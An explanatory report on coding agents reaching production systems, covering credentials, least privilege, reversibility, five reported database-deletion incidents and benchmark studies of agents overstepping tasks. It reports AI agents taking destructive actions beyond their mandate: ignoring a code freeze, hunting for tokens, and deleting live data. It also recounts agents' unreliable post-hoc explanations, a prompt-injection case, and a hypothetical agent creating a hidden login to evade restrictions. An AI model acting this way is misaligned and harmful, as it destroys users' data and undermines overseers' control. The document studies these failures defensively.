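# Protecting production systems and customer-facing channels from autonomous coding agents

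## What can a coding agent reach besides the code?

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model that works on software by itself. It reads files, runs commands and calls outside services over many steps, usually after a person has set the task. Because it can do more than write code, its mistakes can affect more than the code. An agent at the software company PocketOS deleted a live database, and an agent can email real customers or move their money by much the same means. Companies that use agents therefore commonly reserve some actions for people, such as deploying new code, writing to customers, issuing payments or refunds, and changing accounts.

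### From a bug report to production

In an invented example, a small hotel group's booking website can let two guests book the same room if they click at the same moment. A developer asks her agent to find out why and fix it.

The model itself only produces text. A program called the harness determines which of the model's proposed actions may run, and runs them. Each proposed action is a tool call, such as a shell command, a file edit, or a request to a service. The harness returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next step. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical sequence for a request to fix failing tests: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again.

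The agent finds that the booking system checks whether a room is free and then writes the booking a few milliseconds later, so a second guest can book the same room in between. The agent writes a test that reproduces the problem, fixes the code, and adds a database rule that allows only one booking per room per night. Adding the rule requires a migration, which is a scripted change to a database's structure or contents. All of this happens on the developer's laptop, against a test database of made-up guests, so she can discard the work if the agent gets it wrong.

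Next the agent saves its change on a branch (a separate line of the code's history) and opens a pull request, which proposes adding the branch to the shared code. A colleague reads and merges it. In many teams the merge starts a pipeline, a server that builds the system, tests it again and deploys it. Deploying means putting a new version of code, configuration or infrastructure into production, the live systems and data that customers use. Many teams rehearse on a staging copy before the migration runs against the real bookings.

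It fails there because the real table already contains eleven double bookings, which the new rule forbids. Somebody now has to decide which guest keeps each room, delete the other booking, write to the guest who lost the room and refund them. None of that is programming, but an agent told to "fix the double bookings" could plausibly treat all of it as part of the job, and on many laptops it would be able to do it.

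### Credentials within reach

A coding agent can reach systems beyond the code through credentials, which are passwords, keys and tokens that let whoever holds them act on a system. Developers keep these where their tools can read them, so the agent's commands can read them too.

The project folder often holds a file named .env with the database address and a few service tokens. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes this file as a convenience, not a security boundary. If the agent is allowed to read the file, the secrets enter its context, and a written instruction not to read secrets does not block access.

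Other credentials sit in environment variables, which are named values that a shell passes to the programs it starts. A command that the agent runs can inherit them, including API keys and database addresses. *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex can pass on all variables, a minimal set or none, and can remove those whose names contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. That filter helps, but it checks only names, so it misses a variable called DATABASE_URL, which often contains a database password.

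An agent can often use cloud command-line tools without searching for credentials, since the developer has usually logged in already. Willison (2025) reprinted an account by the programmer Steve Yegge, who had deliberately given an agent access to his production systems on Google Cloud. Yegge said the agent "promptly wiped a production database password and locked my network." His account is only a couple of sentences long and has no technical detail, so it's hard to say what the agent was trying to do.

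Email and payment providers typically identify a customer by an API key, a string sent with each request. The key's permission scope is the set of actions and resources it allows. If the scope is broad enough, a script on a developer's laptop can issue refunds with the same key that a booking site uses to charge cards.

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, adds remote-server keys, code-hosting tokens and package-publishing tokens to the inventory. Most of these are bearer secrets, meaning anyone who holds them can use them from any machine. The preprint cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside services. Of those servers, 88% required credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens.

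Agents also run into missing credentials during ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 12% of the times Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so to request missing credentials, tokens or access. The figure is rough because Claude itself classified the reasons. It is better for an agent to stop and ask for credentials than to go looking for them itself.

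### Whose permissions the agent uses

An operating system normally gives a program the rights of the account that started it. When a developer starts a coding agent's harness, the harness and the commands it starts therefore run with her rights. Anthropic tells its users that Claude can do anything they can do from the command line. A remote service that receives a valid token cannot distinguish the agent's requests from the developer's. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "ambient authority" for credentials and permissions that are automatically available wherever a program runs.

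This arrangement was tolerable for people. The hotel group gave its developer production access on the understanding that she'd use it a few times a year and think first. The agent gets the same access without any such understanding. It also reads text from strangers as part of its work and, as Ganesan points out, acts at machine speed without a person checking each step. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo grant that running agents under local user accounts is convenient, but they object that the agent can then impersonate the user with broad access and that the organisation can no longer prove who did what.

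The old remedy is least privilege, which gives an identity only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as the task needs them. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) applies this to agents by deriving permissions from the task, so an agent fixing a failing test doesn't also get write access to the pipeline. This is harder to build than to describe. Nobody could have listed the right permissions for the booking bug that morning, because it looked like a code problem until the migration failed.

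Harnesses can still limit the access an agent inherits. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default runs commands with no network access and lets them write only inside the project folder. The version that OpenAI hosts makes secrets available during setup and removes them before the agent starts work. If an agent finds a payment key on a laptop, it can't use the key without network access. This protection weakens once the developer turns the network on, which many ordinary tasks require.

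Claude Code relies more on checking each action against allow, ask and deny rules. Recent versions also use an automated approver, a second model that allows or blocks actions in place of a person.

### Reversibility and blast radius

Any such check needs a way to sort actions, mainly by reversibility and blast radius. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo an action's effects, and blast radius is the most damage a single action can do.

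Reversibility is harder to define. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a preprint from a small Singapore company, sets requirements for exact restoration: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever acted must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An edit to a source file on the laptop easily meets the requirements, and Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before changing it. Anthropic warns that no such snapshot exists for databases, outside services or deployments. Deleting a bookings table fails the second requirement if only the hosting team can restore the backup. Sending an email fails the third once the email is delivered, whatever the sender does next.

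Restoring a system to an earlier state can erase work that other people have done since. If the hotel group restores last night's backup, it loses every booking made after that backup. Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this on a small scale with SQLite, a small database program. An agent created a table, and somebody else added a row to it. The undo step dropped the table, which made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted but also deleted the other person's row.

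When nobody can restore the old state, a second action can sometimes make up for the first, which engineers call compensation. *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible only when no compensation exists or when its cost is prohibitive. Under that definition, a hotel's mistaken refund is a borderline case because the hotel can ask the guest to pay again, but the guest can decline.

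The right label for a tool depends so much on its surroundings that even careful labelling is unreliable. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. They put 333 in the lowest class, which covers read-only calls, and 115 of the other 203 in the highest, where recovery can't be counted on. Sufi then reviewed a sample with AI assistance, and only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the first labels, while 67 were more severe. The order of the classes seems more trustworthy than the share of tools in each.

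Agents call harmless tools far more often than dangerous ones. Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, and Claude judged 0.8% of the actions irreversible, such as emailing a customer. That would be about 8,000 actions, though the figure depends on Claude's judgement and some of the actions may have been simulated.

Blast radius depends mainly on the credential the agent uses. The same delete command that takes the developer an afternoon to recover from on her test database would wipe out every guest's reservation on the live one. Blast radius is also separate from reversibility. A bad deploy reaches all customers at once, but the team can often restore the previous version within minutes, whereas an email to a single guest can't be recalled.

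The UT Austin lecture *Authorization you build* sorts effects into tiers by consequence and reversibility and assigns each tier a default control. The table applies these controls to the booking system. The lecture doesn't mention refunds, but by its logic they belong in the same tier as emails and deploys.

| Action | Can the team undo it? | Blast radius | Default control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a log | Nothing to undo | None directly, unless the log holds secrets | Automatic |
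| Edit a local file | Yes, from saved history | One working copy | Automatic, with a record of the change |
| Open a pull request | Mostly; readers may have seen it | The shared project | Notify the team |
| Deploy | Code usually, migrated data not always | Every customer | A person approves the exact action |
| Email customers | No | Every recipient | A person approves the exact action |
| Refund a payment | Only if the guest pays again | One payment, or as many as the key allows | A person approves the exact action |

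The last three rows describe an approval gate, where an action waits until a named person or an automated checker allows it. The lecture calls for two people or an emergency procedure to delete data outright.

The low rows are riskier than they look. NIST notes that keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs, so an agent that can only read can still find keys that give it more access.

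Anthropic makes a similar distinction in Claude Code's auto mode, the setting that uses the automated approver. Edits inside the project folder skip the check because the team can review them later. The approver still checks production deploys and direct pushes to the main branch, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains.

### Why an agent might do the wrong thing

The same post, from March 2026, gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The first is overeagerness, which means the agent tries to help by taking a step the user did not authorize. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. In the booking system, a similar search could find the production password.

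An agent can also misjudge how much an action will affect. It might empty a database called bookings_test, which looks disposable, when the front desk uses it to train new staff. In a related case from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, even though that job could have belonged to somebody else.

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material the agent reads to redirect it from the user's task. Ganesan recounts a 2025 case in which a malicious bug report in a public project led an agent to read private code and publish it in a public pull request. A single broadly scoped token allowed both actions. The case also shows that a pull request can belong much higher in the table when strangers can read it.

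The fourth reason is misalignment, where the model pursues a goal of its own. For example, an agent might quietly create a spare login for itself so it could get around later restrictions. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice at the time, but it was describing its own models.

The four causes call for different remedies during training and setup, but they can all lead an agent to run an identical command, and Anthropic's defence in every case is to block it. Anthropic tuned its automated approver to catch overeagerness and honest mistakes because it had examples of only those two from its own testing.

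## What has gone wrong when agents touched production?

Overeagerness and honest mistakes also fit most public reports of coding agents damaging live systems. In five widely reported cases between July 2025 and July 2026, nobody described an attacker or a planted instruction. The agents were doing routine work with access that somebody had left within their reach, and each reportedly deleted something live. Most of the lost data was recovered, in two cases because the hosting company held a copy that the customer couldn't see.

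The evidence is uneven. Two users wrote long first-hand accounts, anonymous employees and their employer disagree about what happened in one case, and the evidence for the most recent case is largely a Reddit post.

### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a platform where an agent builds programs from users' descriptions. Fortune reported that month that the project was under a "code and action freeze", which should have stopped every change to the live system. The agent ran commands against the live database anyway and deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

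Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database. The agent evidently had write access to live data as part of its normal setup, so it didn't have to find a credential first. The freeze seems to have existed only as an instruction to the model. When users complained about it, Masad promised a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them, which Replit would have needed less if a freeze had already blocked writes.

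The agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function would not work in this situation, but he recovered the data himself. Replit then began separating development and production databases automatically and worked on its rollback system.

Much of the coverage focused on the agent's apology. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had panicked on seeing empty query results and had ignored an order to ask permission first. PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool* put the panic in its headline. Such statements are poor evidence of cause, because a language model asked to explain a deletion will produce a plausible explanation. It can get the commands right by rereading the session, but nothing shows that it can report why it chose them. The agent was also wrong about the one thing Lemkin could check, whether the data could be recovered, since he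 did get it back. He told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's statements instead of relying on them.

The Stack reasonably questioned the case as a whole, because Lemkin had not posted his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and "production" arguably overstated the status of a project he had built quickly to test Replit. Without the prompts, it is hard to say how clearly he worded the freeze. Masad's admission is less affected because it doesn't depend on them.

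### Kiro and AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

Much less is known about the next case, which involves a far larger company. Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon both sells and uses itself. In mid-December 2025, an interruption affected Cost Explorer, a tool that customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, use to track their spending.

Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, that Kiro concluded it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. GeekWire reported their account alongside Amazon's response. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention, and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable."

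Amazon replied in *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI* (2026) that user error, specifically a misconfigured role, had caused the interruption. An AWS role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or with a person typing commands. It added that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it.

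These accounts are more compatible than they sound. Amazon doesn't deny in its reply that Kiro deleted the environment, and the employees' account could be true even if the role was misconfigured. Kiro may have chosen to delete the environment and been able to do so because its role was too broad. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have done the same damage, but outsiders can't judge whether an engineer would have, because Amazon's reply doesn't include the task, the role's permissions, or the commands Kiro ran.

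The restriction that followed makes sense under either version. Amazon introduced what it called numerous safeguards and named one, mandatory peer review for production access. It also said it would have done this regardless of the event's size, because it reviews every incident for lessons.

Amazon and the Financial Times also disagree about a second incident. Several employees told the newspaper that AI tools had been involved in two disruptions within a few months. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false," but a spokesperson then acknowledged to GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon. No account describes what an agent did in it.

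### Claude Code and DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev's case is the best documented of the five because he published a timeline and criticised his own decisions step by step. He runs DataTalks.Club, which offers online courses in data engineering. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a different website, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. His *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026) describes what happened next.

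The move relied on Terraform, a program that creates, changes and deletes cloud infrastructure to match a written description. Terraform keeps a state file listing the real resources it manages. Claude advised Grigorev to keep the new site separate, but he added it to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform, which would save him perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Grigorev had recently changed computers, and Terraform's state file was still on the old one. Without that file, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure, so when Claude ran Terraform, it began to build everything a second time. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the command, but Terraform had already created some duplicates. He asked Claude to identify the duplicates and delete only those, using the AWS command-line tool.

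While Claude worked on that, Grigorev copied the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. Claude unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the older one, which listed the whole live course platform. Grigorev didn't notice. Claude then said it would run `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything listed in the state file, because removing the resources through Terraform would be cleaner and simpler than using the AWS tool.

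The command deleted the database, its automated snapshots, the private network, the server cluster and the load balancers. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

The agent used Grigorev's own cloud access, not a stray token. The database had no deletion protection, the live platform had no separate account, and there was no backup outside Terraform's control. Grigorev's timeline also refers to an auto-approve command, which means Terraform skipped its usual confirmation prompt.

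Grigorev read the agent's message before the deletion and let it go ahead, because it seemed logical to use Terraform to remove what Terraform had created. That reasoning held only if the state file listed just the duplicates, and the command didn't show which state file it would use. Grigorev teaches Terraform and still missed the problem, which casts doubt on any safeguard that consists of showing someone a command.

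Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop, which caused the automation to misidentify what was real. In Grigorev's slightly different and more instructive account, the missing state file produced only duplicates, and he lost the database after the old file turned up during the cleanup.

He found no usable snapshot in the AWS console. Around midnight he upgraded to a support plan with a one-hour response time for production incidents, which added about 10% to his cloud costs. Support staff found a snapshot on their side and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One restored table had 1,943,200 rows. The Tom's Hardware headline, *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, doesn't mention the recovery, but the article says the story had "a happy ending of sorts".

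Grigorev no longer lets agents execute Terraform commands. He reviews each plan and runs every destructive action himself. He also turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, moved the state file to shared storage, and set up a nightly job that restores the latest backup to a new database and checks that the database is readable. He points out that anyone can switch deletion protection off with another command, so it makes deletion harder but doesn't rule it out. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he argued that limiting access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command.

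### PocketOS, Cursor and Railway, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to run reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and kept its database on Railway, a cloud hosting company. The founder, Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026), on X while his customers were still without their records.

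The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the disk that holds a service's data. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and hadn't realised it could do anything else, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent sent Railway's programming interface (API) a single `volumeDelete` request for the production volume. Crane said the whole thing took nine seconds.

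Railway guarded against this only in its dashboard, where it waited 48 hours before deleting a volume. Deletions through the API were immediate. Railway's staff knew about this gap. On 13 April a customer, antjanlaban (2026), reported in *Postgres volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong production volume with the same request, though they did not mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the recovery window applied only to the dashboard.

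The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane posted on Saturday 25 April that it had happened the previous afternoon, on a Friday, and he called 23 April the day before the incident. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page, part of a public collection of reports about harm from AI, gives the same date. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, an ABC News report (Leib, 2026), describes Sunday as the day after the incident, but Sunday was the day after Crane's post.

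Crane wrote in that post that the volume's backups were lost along with it and that the newest backup he could restore was three months old. Rental companies opened on Saturday morning with no record of who was coming to collect a car. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

On Sunday 26 April, Crane wrote that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had got the data restored within 30 minutes, and Cooper later confirmed this to ABC News. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (2026), states that the customer is back "with all their data." Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. The OECD's incident monitor still listed "significant data loss" on Monday 27 April in an AI-generated entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*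 (2026).

PocketOS therefore seems to have lost more than 30 hours of normal operation but little or no data. However, the claim that "all" the data was recovered comes from Railway, and nobody independent has checked it. Cooper also counted the 30 minutes from when he and Crane got in touch, by which time the database had been gone for over a day.

Abdelwahab explained that customers can schedule their own backups and that Railway separately stores disaster backups at another site. The agent's request made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard, so Crane's claim that they were gone matched everything he could see, as well as the warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Recovering them required someone inside Railway to look for them. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views and the attention of a chief executive. The forum thread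 from 13 April got a single reply, and Railway's system later marked it as solved for lack of activity, so it's hard to know whether Railway could have recovered that customer's data too.

Crane relied heavily on a written "confession" that he had asked the agent for. It is no better as evidence than the apology from Replit's agent. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That is plausible, but the request it sent contains only a volume's identifier, which doesn't show what the agent expected. The agent also quoted a rule that it claimed to have broken, but that rule forbids destructive git commands (which alter the saved history of code) and, read literally, doesn't cover a request to Railway's API. The request itself is much better evidence, and both Crane and Railway published it.

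Railway changed the API within days. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that volumes deleted through the API now stay recoverable for 48 hours, as in the dashboard. The company also delayed deleting the backups and promised to make it clearer what each token can access when customers create one. The delay is a good fix because it doesn't rely on anybody recognising a dangerous request in advance, and it would have helped the customer of 13 April as much as it would have helped Crane.

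### Claude Opus 5, Prisma and Supabase, July 2026

The latest case is also the least certain. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), a developer reported that Claude Opus 5 had reset a personal project's production database on 28 July 2026 while repairing its schema, or table structure. The developer had connected the agent to the database, which was hosted on Supabase. One of the entry's three reports is the developer's own Reddit post, and the other two seem to retell it. One of those two dates the reset to early August, which can't be right because the maker of the database tool involved had already responded to such a case by 30 July.

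That tool was Prisma, which developers use to define and change databases. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`. A diff normally only compares two things, but Madden (2026), writing for Prisma in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explained how this one could delete data. To plan a migration, older versions of Prisma replay all the earlier migrations in a disposable copy called the shadow database, which Prisma wipes at the start of each run without asking. Prisma usually creates this copy itself, but some hosts don't allow that, so the user has to supply the address of one.

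The agent reportedly gave Prisma the address of the live database. Prisma treated that database as disposable and dropped all 22 tables. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

Anyone approving that command would have had to notice one wrong address in a line that otherwise looked like a comparison. Prisma's documentation warned users not to give the two databases the same address, but that warning could not stop the command from running.

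Madden described a similar accident in which a request to change one field ended with 87 dropped tables because a project's .env file pointed at production. He also noted that error messages in database tools make such accidents more likely. When no one is at the keyboard to confirm a destructive command, the tool stops and prints a message that often names the flag for overriding the protection, such as "Use --force to run this command without user interaction." The message gives a person a second chance to think, but an agent trying to make the command succeed may treat it as the next instruction.

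Prisma had added safeguards to its tools before July. Version 6.5 stopped offering to reset the database, and when version 6.15 detects an agent, it blocks the most destructive commands until a human consents. Version 8, which Madden was promoting, has no reset command and no shadow database. The company can't have built it in the two days after this incident, so the case illustrated a change already under way. Madden also conceded that no tool can stop an agent that holds the database's credentials from connecting directly and running any command.

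### Who took the blame

Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway. He faulted Cursor because its documentation advertised guardrails that could stop commands from destroying production environments, and because the rules it gave its agent were only text for the model to read. He also cited earlier complaints, including a bug in Cursor's read-only planning mode that a Cursor team member had acknowledged in December 2025. He considered Railway's failures arguably worse because they affected every customer with production data on the platform.

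Railway accepted part of this. Abdelwahab agreed that the API should have had an undo, and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. He disputed Crane's claim that Railway offered no narrower tokens, listing ones limited to a single project or environment. Both men may be partly right. A token limited to staging would have protected the live database, but Abdelwahab didn't describe an ordinary token that could only change domains. Cooper put more of the blame on the customer's side, telling ABC News about a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token.

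Railway's users were similarly divided. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread opened by sungkhum, one reply said that people who don't leave a production key in a random file "should be fine", while others wanted safer tokens.

In other cases, too, people placed the blame differently. Masad called the Replit deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible, which put the fault on his own product. Amazon blamed the users, who were its own engineers. Madden argued that database deletions by agents are "tool failures" and that agents only run into existing hazards faster than people do. Grigorev wrote that the incident was his fault because he had delegated commands he should have checked and trusted backups he had never tried to restore.

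Several of these explanations serve the interests of those who gave them. Amazon sells Kiro, and Madden's employer makes the tool he recommends as the cure. Abdelwahab promotes Railway's own connection for agents and claims that its fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent "to go rogue." That claim is too strong, because an agent can still misuse a permitted tool. Grigorev's account is easier to believe because it reflects badly on him.

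The explanations are also largely compatible. In the PocketOS case, a narrower token, a deletion delay or an agent that stopped to ask would have prevented the outage on its own. Which missing safeguard was the real cause matters a great deal for deciding who pays, but arguing over it doesn't help much in deciding what to build.

So far, users and their customers have borne most of the losses from these incidents. Grigorev has a larger monthly bill. Crane lost a weekend to manual repairs and contacted lawyers. Abdelwahab's post doesn't mention compensation. The newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs reported that Replit refunded Lemkin, but it is a weak source, and a refund covers only the price of the service, not the value of the data.

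### The five cases compared

| Case and task | Access the agent used | Reported damage | Missing barrier | Recovery | Restriction that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025: building an app during a freeze | Built-in access to the live database | Records on over 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies | Separate databases; a freeze that blocked writes | Lemkin recovered the data | Automatic separation of development and production |
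| Kiro, December 2025: task not public | A misconfigured role, per Amazon | 13-hour interruption of Cost Explorer in one region, per the Financial Times | Peer review of production access | Service returned | Mandatory peer review |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026: removing duplicate resources | The owner's cloud access | The live platform and 2.5 years of records | Deletion protection; a separate account; independent backups | AWS restored a hidden snapshot after about 24 hours | Only Grigorev runs Terraform |
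| PocketOS, April 2026: routine work in staging | An account-wide token in an unrelated file | The live database and over 30 hours of operation | A narrower token; a deletion delay in the API | Railway restored the data, in full by its own account | 48-hour delay on API deletions |
| Supabase and Prisma, July 2026: repairing a schema | Production access that the developer granted | 22 tables | A check on the shadow database's address | Developer recovered or rebuilt most content | None reported by the developer |

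### What five cases can't show

Nobody publishes the sessions in which an agent changed a live system and nothing went wrong, so we can't tell from the five cases how often agents cause this kind of damage. Estimates of how often they overstep have to come from tests and usage data. Cases are also more likely to become public when the loss is dramatic or the user has a large following, and a company that quietly restores a backup has little reason to tell anyone.

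Four of the five cases involved Anthropic's models, including the Replit case, where The Stack identified Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. This doesn't show that those models are more likely to delete databases, because a widely used model will appear in more accidents even if it makes errors no more often than others. Users have made similar complaints about competitors. In *Critical Bug Report*, posted on Google's developer forum, a user of Google's Antigravity coding tool with Gemini 3.1 Pro reported losing an entire Supabase database during an attempt to fix a login problem. Someone replying to *Agent decides (again) to wipe entire DB*, a similar complaint on Cursor's forum, claimed that this happens with all AI coding tools. Neither post includes logs that would let an outsider check the story.

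There are almost no independent investigations of these incidents. Amazon examined its own incident, Railway described its own platform, and Grigorev and Crane each wrote about their own companies. Press reports and incident databases mostly repeat these accounts and sometimes add errors. For example, Leib's ABC News report calls Cursor "Railway's AI code editor", but a different company makes Cursor.

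People delete databases too. The Railway customer of 13 April reported making the same mistake, with the same request, as the agent at PocketOS. An incident report from the UK's Ministry of Justice describes a cleanup script that removed more from a data catalogue than intended, and staff needed up to two and a half hours to restore the service. A fair comparison would count destructive errors per change for people and for agents with the same access, but none of the companies in these cases has released those figures. One difference is that the customer of 13 April meant to delete a volume and picked the wrong one, whereas nobody at PocketOS had asked for a deletion.

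## How often do agents go beyond what they were asked to do?

Accident reports can't show how often agents go beyond what they were asked to do, so researchers run tests. They decide what an agent may touch, give it a task in a sealed-off copy of a system, and check afterwards what it changed. The violation rates they report range from 0.2% to 84.7%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what each team counts as a violation and which runs it leaves out.

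### Requests that leave something out

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents respond to vague instructions for operations work. Its 69 tasks, such as closing issues or rolling back a staging release, are each based on a documented accident, a known vulnerability or a tool's documented behaviour. Each task's instruction has 32 versions, 2,208 in all, which vary in how clearly they state the action, how exactly they name the target, and whether they place the work on a contained system or on a shared or production one. The files and the correct action stayed the same across the versions of a task, so any change in an agent's behaviour came from the wording.

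A run counted as overstepping if the agent changed something other than the intended target, or did something broader or more destructive than the task needed. A program checked this by comparing the system before and after each run. The team tested five combinations of harness and model, all with confirmation prompts switched off.

The agents overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of runs, depending on the combination of model and harness. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 55.8% to 67.8%, because it counts only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, Claude Code with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate. DeepSeek-V4 in OpenCode, an open-source harness, had the highest, but it also got the most tasks exactly right (36.8%) because it acted in 83% of runs and hardly ever stopped to ask. In runs where they acted, the two combinations overstepped about equally often.

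Naming the target made the biggest difference. When the instruction identified it exactly, agents that acted did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs. That fell to 8.6% with the vaguest references, which fitted several candidates. Blast radius hardly affected whether agents acted. They did so in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared or production ones. This suggests that agents may not slow down by themselves near live systems, although the only danger signal here was a change in the wording of the request.

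The overall rates depend heavily on the mix of prompts. Three quarters of the prompts don't fully specify the target, and an agent that picks among several candidates will usually pick the wrong one. Real requests may well be clearer on average.

### How "clean up old branches" becomes a deletion

One of the 69 tasks is deleting stale branches, and Anthropic's incident log includes a real case. A user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a pattern that matched their names, and issued a delete command.

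Suppose the hotel group's developer types the same words. She has nine branches on her laptop, and the shared server has forty, most of them her colleagues'. The agent looks at the server because most of the clutter is there. It takes "old" to mean no changes for 90 days and "clean up" to mean delete. Nearly all the branches that qualify have names starting with `feature/2025-`, so it writes one command that deletes every branch matching that pattern. One of those branches contains a colleague's half-finished switch to a new payment provider, which he put aside in the spring.

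On a laptop, Git's ordinary delete command refuses to remove a branch with unmerged work unless the user forces it, but Git doesn't make this check when deleting a branch from a server. The colleague can upload the branch again if he still has a copy, but the work may be gone if he has changed computers since, as Grigorev had.

The agent overstepped twice by Ji and colleagues' definitions, although it never disobeyed an instruction and each of its guesses was reasonable. The colleague's branch was the wrong target, and the pattern was broader than the task needed. Anthropic says its automated approver would block the deletion because the request was vague, the action was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only her local branches. The approver's general rule is to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. That rule is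 strict, but it fits this case well because the developer didn't choose the server, the 90 days or the pattern.

The agent could have settled the matter in seconds by showing the user a list of the branches and their owners and asking about them. How often an agent asks depends on the harness as well as the model. Ji and colleagues found that OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside Codex and 10.5% inside OpenCode. They suspect, but didn't test, that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model an explicit way to ask.

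### Harmless tasks with something to break

Agents also overstep on requests that can be completed safely as written. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to tidy a folder containing two project files, two junk files and `.env.old`, which held the only copy of a production database address and API key. Three of the four products they tested deleted `.env.old`.

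They did about 7,500 runs of 500 such tasks, using Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenHands with six models. An action counted as overeager if the user hadn't authorized it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changed something or read from a sensitive location such as a folder of login keys. A run counted as overeager if it included at least one such action.

Agents overstepped in 0.2% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model, with an average of 10.8%. The product mattered more than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and 1.1% inside OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing. This caution doesn't seem to have reduced task completion much, since OpenHands finished slightly more of its tasks than Claude Code (74.8% against 69.9%), although the OpenHands figures exclude runs that timed out.

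Qu and colleagues also tested the effect of stating in the prompt what the agent was allowed to touch. On 76 paired tasks, Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 overstepped 17.1% of the time without that statement and never with it. The difference shrank to 2.6 percentage points when the team also varied the other features of the tasks, so the first result doesn't show that stating the scope is enough to solve the problem.

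The absolute rates probably overstate how often agents overstep in ordinary work. The team kept a task only if a scripted reckless agent would set off more of its traps than a scripted cautious one, so every task contains at least one trap. The automatic scoring also raised false alarms. When a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of the flagged ones were fine, and these were all in one category of task. *SNARE* (2026) used scenarios designed to draw out overeager behaviour and found it in 19.51% of harmless tasks, across four agents and five models.

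Reported rates depend just as much on what counts as a violation. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), the worst performer on system tasks created test scripts or drafts that nobody had requested in 79% of runs, which is mostly a nuisance. The worst performer on file-management tasks changed unrelated files in 21.50% of cases. Only these file changes resemble what happened to `.env.old`.

### Workspaces that can be damaged

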